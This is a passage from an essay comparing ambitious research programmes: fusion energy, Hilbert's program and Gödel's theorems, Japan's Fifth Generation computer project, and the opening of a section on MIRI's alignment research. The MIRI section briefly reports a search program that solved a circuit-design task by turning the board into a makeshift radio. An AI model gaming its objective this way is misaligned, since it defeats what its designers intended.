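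Assembly has gone better since the 2024 revision. Workers installed the sixth of the reactor chamber's nine modules almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They lowered the seventh into place on 25 and 26 November 2026. The last two are due in spring or the second quarter of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

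A private machine will probably reach a gain of 1 before ITER does. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, a much smaller tokamak with stronger magnets, in Massachusetts. Its stated mission is a gain of at least 2. The company raised another $1 billion in July 2026 (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). Shankland (2026) predicts on the company's blog that SPARC will be the second machine to achieve net fusion energy, after NIF (*Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*). Wurzel and Hsu list it for 2027, but SPARC has not yet produced results that would test either forecast.

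Governments have become more careful about dates. The European Commission published a fusion strategy on 2 December 2026 with a deadline of 2034. Feore explains that the deadline applies to the regulations and finance that companies would need to build power plants, not to generating electricity.

### What a good measure was worth

Fusion had a far better measure of progress, the triple product, than the War on Cancer or Strategic Computing had. Physicists could use it to compare very different machines, see how far ahead the tokamak was, and calculate roughly what the next machine had to achieve. Its steady improvement over decades also gave sponsors good evidence that the field was advancing.

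TFTR set its record in February 1995, but Congress still cut fusion spending by about a third for the following fiscal year, because cheap oil and the pressure to balance the federal budget mattered more than the triple product. TFTR closed in 1997. Two years later Michael Holland, who examined the fusion budget for the White House, said that his office saw fusion "as a science program and not an energy technology program".

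The triple product also becomes less useful as machines improve. In laser fusion, the best shots now have lower triple products than some earlier ones, because a pellet that burns well flies apart sooner. Wurzel and Hsu therefore compare gains instead for NIF shots after the one in August 2021.

In their earlier paper, Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain as one of three equally important requirements for fusion energy, alongside economics and public acceptance. They point out that most private fusion companies have chosen designs with lower triple products than tokamaks have reached, in the hope that these designs will make cheaper power plants.

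Much of the engineering on the American planners' 1976 list also remains to be done. In November 2026 the British agency planning a prototype plant called STEP invited bids for work worth £138 million, according to nuclear-news' *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme* (2026). The agency wants partners to work on four things that were on that list: the fuel cycle, the control system, the integration of the whole plant, and the blanket that will surround the plasma and breed tritium.

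## Hilbert's program

Hilbert's program tried in the 1920s to give mathematics a foundation that nobody could reasonably doubt. David Hilbert, a mathematician at the University of Göttingen in Germany, wanted to write all of mathematics in a formal language and then prove that it contained no contradictions. This objective was impossible from the start, unlike a fusion power plant, which is late but possible as far as anyone knows. Kurt Gödel, a 24-year-old logician in Vienna, discovered the impossibility in 1930 while trying to help achieve Hilbert's objective.

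### The objective

In the late 19th century, mathematicians began to treat infinite collections as finished objects, and some of their reasoning led to contradictions. Bertrand Russell found the best-known one in the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. If this set contains itself, then it doesn't, and if it doesn't, then it does. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer wanted to give up much of the usual reasoning about infinity. Hilbert thought this would destroy most of mathematics. In 1921 he proposed a way to keep it all and, as he later put it, "dispose of the foundational questions in mathematics as such once and for all". Zach, in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, describes the two parts of the plan:

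1. **Formalise mathematics.** This means writing every statement as a string of symbols, choosing some strings as axioms, and fixing rules for deriving new strings from old ones. Two of Hilbert's axioms were a = a and a′ ≠ 0, where a′ is the number after a. His main rule leads from "S" and "S implies T" to "T". A proof is then a list of strings that anyone can check without knowing what they mean.
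2. **Prove by finitary means that the system is consistent.** A system is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its negation from the axioms. Any statement at all follows from a contradiction, so it is enough to show that no proof ends in 0 ≠ 0.

Finitary reasoning deals only with finite objects that a person can survey completely. Hilbert wrote numbers as rows of strokes, so that 2 is 11 and 3 is 111. Joining them in either order gives 11111, which shows that 2 + 3 = 3 + 2. For a given prime p, "there is a prime between p + 1 and p! + 1" is also finitary, because it is short for a finite list of possibilities, but "there is a prime greater than p" is not finitary on its own, because the list never ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Hilbert gave only examples like these and never defined exactly which methods he would accept.

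Hilbert also aimed for completeness and a decision procedure. A system is complete if every statement in its language, such as "infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2", has either a proof or a disproof. A decision procedure is a mechanical method for determining whether any given formula is provable. Hilbert's school wanted one for first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists".

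The simpler logic without "for all" and "there exists" is consistent and has a decision procedure. Its formulas consist of letters that stand for statements, joined by words such as "not" and "implies". Each way of making the letters true or false is a case. Every axiom is true in all cases, and the rule never leads from true formulas to a false one, so every provable formula is true in all cases. "A and not A" is false in all cases, so it has no proof, and the logic is consistent. In 1918 Hilbert's assistant Paul Bernays also proved the converse, that every formula true in all cases has a proof. Checking every case therefore decides whether a formula has a proof. Logicians call this logic complete too, but in the sense that every formula true in all cases has a proof. The formula "A" is true in some cases and false in others, so it has neither a proof nor a disproof.

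### Why it looked attainable

Hilbert expected the consistency proof to be fairly easy. In *On the infinite* (Hilbert, 1926), he pointed out that a formal proof is a concrete, visible object, even when its subject is infinity. Showing that no proof ends in a contradiction is then like showing that the square root of 2 is irrational, where one proves that no pair of whole numbers has that ratio. He also had a suitable system of logic available, which Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had published in *Principia Mathematica*.

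Hilbert's school mainly worked by removing references to infinity from proofs. Hilbert introduced a symbol for "a number that has property A, if any number does". Suppose someone had a proof of 0 = 1 that used this symbol once. Replacing the symbol with 0 throughout turns every axiom in the proof into a calculation. If one of the calculations is false, it reveals a number that does have property A, and using that number instead of 0 makes them all true. Either way, the axioms become true statements about particular numbers. Correct rules cannot lead from those to 0 = 1, so the proof cannot exist. The method becomes extremely complicated when one such symbol occurs inside another.

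Wilhelm Ackermann used this method in his 1924 dissertation to try to prove that analysis, the theory underlying calculus, is consistent, but his proof contained a mistake. John von Neumann found a correct proof for a weaker system, without the axiom of induction (if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it). Ackermann then revised his method, and he and Bernays believed that it could prove the consistency of all of first-order arithmetic, the basic theory of whole numbers.

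Hilbert wrote in *The Foundations of Mathematics* (1927) that for ordinary analysis only a "purely mathematical proof of finiteness" remained. The next year he told an international congress that his colleagues had proved number theory consistent. In a speech in Königsberg on 8 September 1930, he insisted that every mathematical problem is solvable (MAA, *David Hilbert's Radio Address*). German radio broadcast four minutes of the speech, which Smith translated in *Hilbert's 1930 Radio Address* (2004). Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem at another meeting in Königsberg that same month.

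### Gödel's theorems

Gödel was working on the programme's main open problem, a consistency proof for analysis. In *Kurt Gödel, 'Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme'*, Zach sets out the argument Gödel found instead. It applies to any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and has mechanically checkable proofs.

1. **Turn formulas into numbers.** Gödel gave each symbol a code. The code for 0 is 1, and the code for f, meaning "the number after", is 3. He then used the codes as powers of successive primes. The formal name for the number one is f0, so its code is 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Every number breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the symbols from the number. A proof is a list of formulas, so it has a code too.
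2. **Turn facts about proofs into arithmetic.** "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" is now a relation between two numbers, which anyone can check by calculation. Gödel showed that whenever the relation holds between two particular numbers, the system contains a proof that it holds. Whenever it fails, the system contains a proof that it fails.
3. **Build a sentence about itself.** By inserting a formula's own code into it, Gödel constructed a sentence, G, that is equivalent to "no number is the code of a proof of G".
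4. **Suppose that G has a proof.** Some number is then the code of that proof, and by step 2 the system contains a proof of this fact, which contradicts G. So if the system is consistent, G has no proof.
5. **Suppose that the negation of G has a proof.** The system then contains a proof that some number is the code of a proof of G. But by step 4 no number is, and for each particular number the system contains a proof that it isn't. Gödel had to assume that the system was free of this kind of conflict too. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that ordinary consistency is enough if one uses a slightly different sentence.

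This is the first incompleteness theorem. G is true, since it has no proof, but the system can neither prove nor disprove it. Adding G as a new axiom does not help, because the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own.

The second theorem comes from step 4, which shows that if the system is consistent, then G is true. The reasoning in that step is itself arithmetic about codes, so it can take the form of a proof inside the system. If the system also contained a proof of its own consistency, the two proofs together would give a proof of G, and no such proof exists. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot contain a proof of its own consistency. Such a proof would have been poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system contains a proof of every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

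Hilbert wanted to prove the consistency of all mathematics using only its safest part. Gödel's second theorem rules out even a proof that uses everything in the system. Von Neumann was in the audience at Königsberg and soon worked out the second theorem himself, though Gödel already had it. Von Neumann then found a counterexample to Ackermann's revised method.

### The decision problem

Hilbert said in 1925 that no general method could solve every mathematical problem, but his school still hoped to find a decision procedure for first-order logic. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such procedure exists. To do so, they first had to define exactly what a mechanical method is.

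Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. A table lists what the machine does next for each symbol and each of its finitely many states. One of his examples has four states and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. Turing coded each table as a number, much as Gödel had coded formulas, and the number for this example has 47 digits. He also designed a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine from its tape and imitates it.

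Suppose a machine could determine, from any machine's number, whether that machine prints digits for ever. Turing could then build a machine, H, that goes through all the numbers in order and picks out the machines that do. H prints the first digit of the first such machine, the second digit of the second, and so on. H also prints digits for ever, so it must be on the list itself, say in 50th place. To find its own 50th digit, H has to imitate itself up to that digit, which means imitating itself again, without end. H therefore gets stuck, but it was supposed to print for ever, so the machine assumed at the start cannot exist.

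By a similar argument, no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a 0. Turing then showed how to write, for each machine, a formula of first-order logic that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0. A decision procedure for first-order logic would therefore make it possible for a machine to determine whether any given machine ever prints a 0, so no such procedure exists.

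### Gentzen's proof

In 1936 the German logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that first-order arithmetic is consistent. His proof does not conflict with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, because it uses a principle from outside that system. He defined steps that simplify a proof and showed that repeating them eventually leads to a proof of a special form, which cannot end in a contradiction.

The hard part was showing that the simplification always stops. Gentzen gave each proof a measure of complexity based on ordinals, numbers that continue counting past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω × ω and ω^ω. The limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on is an ordinal called ε₀. The measure starts below ε₀, and every simplifying step lowers it. Gentzen assumed that a decreasing sequence of these ordinals must end. This is easy to see for a sequence that starts at ω, because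 the next term must be an ordinary number, and however large it is, only finitely many steps remain.

Gentzen thought his assumption, transfinite induction up to ε₀, was indisputable, but by Gödel's theorem first-order arithmetic cannot prove it. Most mathematicians readily accept it. But Hilbert wanted to convince people who distrusted reasoning about infinity, and they could question this principle too. Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, writes that consistency proofs let the infinite back in "through a back door".

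### Refuted or reduced?

Some logicians have looked for a way around the second theorem. Gödel at first left open the possibility that some finitary methods do not fit inside the formal systems. But since about 1934 almost everyone has agreed that all the methods Hilbert's school had accepted as finitary fit inside first-order arithmetic. Michael Detlefsen, a philosopher of mathematics, pointed out that consistency can be expressed as a formula in more than one way, and that some versions are provable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these versions rely on unusual definitions of provability that Hilbert would probably have rejected.

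Gödel therefore showed that Hilbert's objective could not be met as stated, and Church and Turing showed that the decision procedure he wanted could not exist. A reduced version of the programme has done well. Harvey Friedman and Stephen Simpson developed reverse mathematics, which identifies the axioms a given theorem needs. Several important theorems, including the Hahn–Banach theorem in analysis, need only a system that is no stronger than finitary reasoning for a large class of statements about numbers. Sieg (1998), in *Proof theory*, reports that most of classical analysis needs only systems that prove nothing about whole numbers beyond what first-order arithmetic proves. Anyone who accepts Gentzen's assumption thus has good reason to trust most of classical analysis.

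The apparent progress of Hilbert's school in the 1920s was a poor guide to how close it was to its goal. Its consistency proofs seemed to cover stronger and stronger systems, and two years before Gödel's result, Hilbert announced that little remained to be done. The progress was misleading partly because no one had noticed a mistake in Ackermann's work. Von Neumann's proof for a weaker system was valid, but it was not evidence that anyone could prove the consistency of full arithmetic.

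The programme had little central funding and no deadline from a sponsor. It was mainly the work of Hilbert, his assistants and students at Göttingen, and a few mathematicians elsewhere. It therefore provides no evidence on whether money, contracts or strong management help directed research. It does show that a goal can be clear, attract some of the best people in the field and still be impossible, whatever the budget. Because the goal was stated precisely, Gödel could prove it impossible. Cancer researchers in 1976, by contrast, had missed their deadline but could not tell from that whether a cure was possible.

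### From formal proofs to proof checkers

Hilbert's program had important byproducts. His school was the first to treat first-order logic as a system in its own right. Gentzen's work grew into proof theory, the mathematical study of proofs. Church and Turing founded computability theory, the study of what machines can and cannot calculate. Turing's universal machine, a single device that can run any program, is also the theoretical model for the modern computer.

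Proof checkers now put into practice Hilbert's idea of a proof that anyone can check without understanding it. Lean, one of the most widely used, is a language for writing formal proofs, with a small core program that checks every step. Its logic owes as much to Russell and to Brouwer's followers as to Hilbert. Engineers use proof checkers to verify software. They verified the seL4 microkernel this way, and Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for specifying who may access what.

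Mathematicians have used Lean for some of the most important recent proofs. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI wrote its September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, fully in Lean. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was on Hilbert's 1900 list of 23 problems. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding a formal statement of it to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

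Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had established:

- Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

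Gödel's and Turing's results rule out a system or method that works for every statement, so they did not prevent mathematicians from settling this single one. But the second incompleteness theorem limits what such a certificate can guarantee. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes set theory, which is part of what Hilbert wanted to justify by finitary means. Because of Gödel's theorem, logicians can only replace this assumption with another one.

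In the 1920s Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl complained that the programme would turn mathematics into a meaningless game of formulas. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis lends his worry some support, because checking it was much quicker than explaining it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his checks of all 175,187 files finished on 21 November without errors. Four days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of only about 76,000 lines, which also passed. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from several AI systems. The 22 November draft was 265 pages and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not fully prove.

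## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was a Japanese government programme to build computers that could reason with knowledge, instead of mainly calculating with numbers. It started in 1982 and cost about ¥54 billion over eleven years. Hilbert had wanted to put mathematics on a foundation of formal logic, and the project's planners wanted to do the same for computing and build working machines. The project produced most of the hardware they had planned, but few people outside it used that hardware, and its programs never came close to the abilities the planners had described in 1981.

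### What the planners promised

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) sponsored the project. By the late 1970s Japanese computers were about as advanced as foreign ones, and MITI wanted the country to move from catching up to inventing. People usually distinguished the first four generations of computers by their components (vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then very dense chips), but the fifth would differ in how it worked.

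A committee began studying fifth-generation computers in 1979 and presented the idea at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), which ran the study, published a summary the following March. JIPDEC (1982) expected the computers to be in wide use in the 1990s. Users would talk to them in everyday language and show them pictures. The machines would learn, draw inferences, translate between languages and write programs from a description of what the user wanted, and their intelligence would "approach that of a human being". JIPDEC hoped they would also help Japan save energy, care for an ageing population and raise productivity in farming and services.

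The technical target was much narrower. Within ten years, the project's researchers were to build a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) takes this target from an overview by Koichi Furukawa, one of the researchers.

### Logic programming

In logic programming, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer answers questions by searching for a proof. The method grew out of automated theorem proving, according to *The Logic Programming Paradigm and Prolog*. Here is a complete program, in English instead of symbols:

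- Hana is a parent of Ken.
- Ken is a parent of Yui.
- X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z.

Suppose a user asks who Yui's grandparent is. The computer proceeds as follows:

1. It matches the question with the rule and sets Z to Yui. It now needs an X and a Y such that X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Yui.
2. It matches the first condition with the first fact, so X is Hana and Y is Ken.
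3. The second condition has become "Ken is a parent of Yui", which matches the second fact.
4. It answers "Hana".

Each match is roughly one logical inference, so this answer took three. If a match leads nowhere, Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, goes back and tries another. In most languages the programmer would have to write out this search. The user can also find Hana's grandchildren with the same three lines.

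The planners wanted a single logic programming language to connect the software to the machine. AI researchers could use it to express knowledge as facts and rules. Engineers could build hardware that made inferences directly, and speed it up by having many processors follow different rules or check different conditions at once. Robert Kowalski, a founder of logic programming, wrote in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* that it was also useful for databases and for specifying software. The researchers and engineers could work separately as long as both kept to the language, but if it proved a poor choice, both the software and the hardware would suffer.

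### The institute, the money and the dates

In 1982 MITI and the Japanese computer companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo, with Kazuhiro Fuchi as research director. Companies lent it researchers for a few years at a time. *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (Gaines) puts their number at 40 early on. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) records that by the 1991 financial year ICOT had 90 researchers, and about 500 more people worked for it under contract.

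MITI paid the whole research budget. The figures below come from Kahaner and, for the last row, Uchida. Japanese financial years run from April to March.

| Stage | Financial years | Purpose | Budget (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–1984 | Basic technologies | 8 |
| Intermediate | 1985–1988 | Parts of the system | 22 |
| Final | 1989–1991 | Complete prototype | 21 |
| Extra year | 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 |
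| Follow-on project | 1993–1994 | Spreading the results | 2.6 |

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives a total of ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, excluding the follow-on project. Including it brings the total to just under ¥57 billion.

Sources date the end of the project anywhere from 1991 to 1995, mostly because they count different stages. The ten-year plan ran until March 1992, the last month of the 1991 financial year. Research and development continued for an extra year and finished in March 1993. *Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) Project in Japan* (Furukawa, 1993) gives that date, and *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (Ueda, 2018) also gives 1993. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) gives March 1995, when the follow-on project ended and ICOT closed. March 1993 is the best date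 for the project itself, because the follow-on had a different aim and less than a fifth of the 1991 budget.

### The machines and KL1

ICOT first built a workstation called the Personal Sequential Inference machine, which ran a version of Prolog one step at a time. Gaines gives the early target as 30,000 inferences per second by the end of 1983. The next stage was to connect many processors, but Prolog had no built-in way to describe several processes running at once and exchanging information.

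Ehud Shapiro, a visiting computer scientist, developed a version of Prolog for parallel computing, as *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) recounts. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT then designed a simpler language, Guarded Horn Clauses, which became the core of the project's main language, KL1. In these languages each rule has a condition called a guard. When several rules could apply, the program picks one whose guard is satisfied and commits to it, whereas Prolog keeps the others to try if the first fails. Committing to one rule makes it easier to coordinate many processors, but it gives up the automatic search through alternatives that had made Prolog attractive for reasoning. Programmers who needed that search had to write it themselves.

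Furukawa called the invention of Guarded Horn Clauses the most important achievement for the project's success. It let one group build parallel hardware for KL1 while another wrote software in that language. The project produced an operating system and five models of the Parallel Inference Machine. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* reports about 1,000 processors in total, and programs that ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. That was a considerable result because reasoning programs branch unpredictably and are hard to divide evenly between processors.

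Furukawa's overview also allows a rough check of the speed target. He forecast that by about 2000 one circuit board would make 20 million inferences per second, 100 times as many as a board in the Parallel Inference Machine. Each of the machine's boards held one processor, so each processor made about 200,000 inferences per second. A thousand processors would make 200 million at best, which is within the target range. However, the thousand processors seem to be the total across all five models, so no single machine was that fast.

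The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's computing society, calls the system the world's fastest and largest computer for processing knowledge, but it had few competitors. In 1984 Gaines thought the only comparable machines were workstations built for the AI language LISP, which had a small specialist market.

### Why the project missed its larger goals

Ordinary processors improved so quickly that specialised ones lost their advantage. In November 1993 ICOT released a program that translated KL1 into C, a common programming language, so that KL1 programs could run on standard machines. Uchida reports 2 million inferences per second on one commercial workstation and 3.7 million on another. If the estimate of 200,000 for each ICOT processor is about right, a single ordinary processor was 10 to 18 times as fast only months after the project ended.

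ICOT could hardly have kept up with the development of conventional processors. The project cost ¥7.2 billion in 1991, its most expensive year. Japan's electronics and communications companies had spent about 300 times as much on research in 1990. Sales of conventional processors to millions of buyers also paid for the next designs.

AI research also moved away from logic. By 1992 MITI was planning a successor called Real World Computing. Philip Treleaven, a British computer scientist, wrote in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992) that replacing "logic" with "neural networks" in the 1982 plan would produce almost the same document as the new project's plan. Neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to write the knowledge down as rules.

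Treleaven defended the choice of logic, arguing that no other approach was available at the time because neural networks were still at least seven years away. That is a fair defence of choosing logic, but there were less risky ways to use it. At the 1981 conference, I. Toda of the telephone company NTT warned that designing a general-purpose machine was extremely difficult in an area where people had little experience. He suggested building machines for particular applications first and letting a general design emerge from them.

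ICOT revised its plans after each stage, and the switch from Prolog to KL1 was a big change, but the project stayed within logic programming. Building five models of the parallel machine gave limited protection against failure, because all five ran KL1. The Manhattan Project's methods of making fissile material had no such shared dependence, so it could drop centrifuges and continue with the rest.

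The project also had few users to judge its machines. Jacques-Louis Lions, a French mathematician, said at the 1981 conference that the planners did not seem to have consulted users enough. The chairman, Tohru Moto-oka, replied that they lacked the resources to broaden the project much. ICOT's researchers later wrote most of the applications themselves. Shapiro (1992) called this arrangement artificial and argued that people who need an application should develop it where they need it. He thought ICOT's programs showed that the approach was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives.

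Companies also showed little interest in the technology. Carl Hewitt, a critic of logic programming, writes in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that Japanese manufacturers refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products. According to Uchida, MITI's evaluation committee for the project concluded that the results were too far from the market's needs for companies to sell them within a few years. Most of the larger programs ran only on ICOT's machines, so outsiders could not easily try them.

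### The alarm abroad

The announcement had its greatest effect before ICOT had built anything. People took MITI's plans seriously because Japanese companies had recently done very well in cars and memory chips. Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI researcher who had lectured at the 1981 conference, and Pamela McCorduck wrote a book warning that Japan would take the lead in computing. In a passage printed in Creative Computing (1984), they compared existing intelligent programs to the first hand-built cars and said Japan meant to mass-produce the equivalent of the Honda Civic.

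American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Texas to do research together. Britain started the Alvey Programme, the European Community started ESPRIT, and fear of Japan helped DARPA win support for Strategic Computing. Gaines noted that journalists often confused the Fifth Generation with a separate MITI project to build faster conventional supercomputers, which threatened American products more directly. He also thought many people in computing welcomed the new money and status.

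The alarm is evidence of MITI's reputation and of people's high hopes for AI, but not of progress in Tokyo. It may still have done some good. Treleaven writes that European companies and universities had little contact before the project, even within one country, and credits the project with changing how governments organised research.

### Failure, or successful basic research?

On 5 June 1992 the New York Times reported that the project was "fizzling to a close" (article reprinted in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The newspaper said that it had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. It blamed MITI's persistence, usually considered a strength, for keeping the project on a path that the industry had left. Fuchi complained that critics had once called the project reckless and were now attacking it for failing to achieve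 such grand goals.

Less than two weeks later Treleaven called it a "major success", though he conceded that some of its forecasts for speech processing had been too ambitious. Shapiro thought the project had reached its technological goals and raised Japan's standing, but had less international impact than people had hoped. Neither was a complete outsider, since Treleaven had spoken at the 1981 conference and Shapiro's work had helped shape KL1.

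Nakamura and Shibuya argue that the project's real goal was basic research for the benefit of the international community, which it achieved, and that it never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. The record from 1981 partly supports them. S. Okamatsu, an official at MITI, told the conference that government support was for basic research and development, and promised only a prototype after ten years. An IBM representative described the plan as high-risk research and expected some of it to fail.

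JIPDEC's summary said the new computers were meant partly to meet international competition, and that the project would help the Japanese computer industry and give the country bargaining power. It also predicted that the machines would be in wide use within about ten years. The table compares what the planners described in 1981 and 1982 with the results.

| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| A prototype with 1,000 processors | About 1,000 processors, apparently spread over five models |
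| 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second | Perhaps 200 million for all the processors together |
| Conversation in speech and everyday language | Experimental programs for understanding language |
| Wide use in the 1990s | Mainly research and teaching |
| Original research, open to other countries | Published results and free software |

The project therefore met much of its engineering target but did not achieve the purpose behind it. Inferences per second measured progress towards intelligence as poorly as computing speed had in Strategic Computing. A machine can make 200 million inferences per second and still be unable to hold a conversation if nobody has found the right facts and rules to give it.

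The emphasis also shifted over time. In 1981 the planners included translation and speech understanding in the system's design. *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (Fuchi, 1987) instead presented the project as a source of basic technologies for future systems, including translation. Basic research had been one of the aims from the start. Because the project had so many stated aims, supporters could later judge it by those it had met, and critics by the rest.

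### What was left afterwards

ICOT made its main software free in 1992. By late 1994, according to Uchida, 2,200 sites in 45 countries had downloaded about 12,000 files, and dozens of universities were teaching with the new version of KL1. That was a respectable audience for research software, but far smaller than the market MITI had once envisioned. One of the better programs, a theorem prover called MGTP, solved some open problems about quasigroups, which are grids where each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column.

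The project also trained people. About 30 of its researchers moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993, and according to the New York Times it taught advanced computer science to hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits it with training a generation of researchers in fields where Japan had been weak. In *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, Odagiri and colleagues (1997) found that borrowing staff from companies suited Japan, where researchers rarely changed employers, and that the knowledge spread beyond the project. They still doubted that the project was a model for later ones.

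Even Hewitt agrees that ICOT was right to emphasise parallel computing, which is now standard. But chipmakers achieved it mostly by putting several conventional processors on one chip, and programmers did not adopt KL1 to program them. The project's main technical legacy is in the study of logic programming languages, a small part of computer science.

Treleaven thought the most valuable part of the project was the planning, in which Japan's experts gathered ideas from around the world, agreed on a direction and shared the result with industry. Planning was also one of the cheapest parts. The government budgeted ¥15 million for its last year, less than one three-thousandth of what MITI then spent on carrying out the plan.

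## MIRI and OpenAI's Superalignment team

The Fifth Generation planners wanted to build intelligent machines based on logic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, later looked for mathematical foundations that would make such machines safe. OpenAI's Superalignment team, formed in 2023, planned to build an AI that could do alignment research itself. Neither MIRI nor the Superalignment team found the full solution it sought. MIRI's leaders lost hope in their main line of research while they still had money for it, and OpenAI closed its team less than a year into a four-year plan.

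### MIRI and the rocket equation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It made technical research its main work in 2013.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out three challenges: building an AI agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying good goals, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein thought testing alone could never justify enough confidence in such an agent. In one experiment they describe, a search program had to design a circuit that produced an oscillating signal, and it turned part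 of the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A superintelligence could find much stranger solutions, so they wanted a formal account of the agent's task before anyone built the agent.

They took computer chess as a model. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly by following every possible sequence of moves. No computer could finish that search, but the method gave engineers something to approximate.

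MIRI's other comparison was with rockets. A grant summary, Future of Life Institute's *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*, likens its work to the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived in 1903, long before spaceflight:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

The equation ignores air and gravity, but it can still rule out some designs. If a rocket is 90% fuel and its exhaust leaves at 3 km/s, it gains 3 × ln 10, or about 6.9 km/s. A low orbit requires about 7.8 km/s, so an engineer could have known in 1903 that this rocket cannot reach orbit.

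MIRI developed the comparison in a fictional dialogue set in a world without Newton's physics, where engineers plan to reach the Moon by pointing a rocket at it. Sol Spiegelman had made much the same comparison about curing cancer. *An Extended Rocket Alignment Analogy* replies that Newtonian mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but far from sufficient, because many of the other problems were at least as hard. Tsiolkovsky also had Newton's laws to start from, while MIRI still had to find out whether intelligent agents followed any laws that simple.

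### Logical induction

One of MIRI's best-known results concerns uncertainty about mathematics. In ordinary probability theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Every provable statement follows from "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfect reasoner has to be as sure of it as of that. This leaves no room for someone who has not yet done the calculation. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, found a way to assign sensible probabilities in the meantime:

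1. For each mathematical statement, imagine a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability, so 30 cents means 30%.
2. A theorem prover slowly works out which statements are true.
3. Traders buy and sell at these prices. Each trader is a strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably fast.
4. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

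If shares in the statements "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 5 cents for larger and larger n, a trader could keep buying them, waiting for earlier ones to pay out before buying more. About one in ten would pay $1, so each 5-cent share would return 10 cents on average, and the trader's profits would grow forever. Prices that meet the criterion must therefore approach 10 cents, provided no fast method can predict the digits any better.

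Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the criterion. They also showed that such a program learns accurate beliefs about its own beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. This result linked the work to alignment, since an advanced AI would have to reason about itself. But the researchers never intended the program for practical use. It has an "abysmal runtime", it doesn't choose actions, and nobody can compute how long its beliefs will take to become good.

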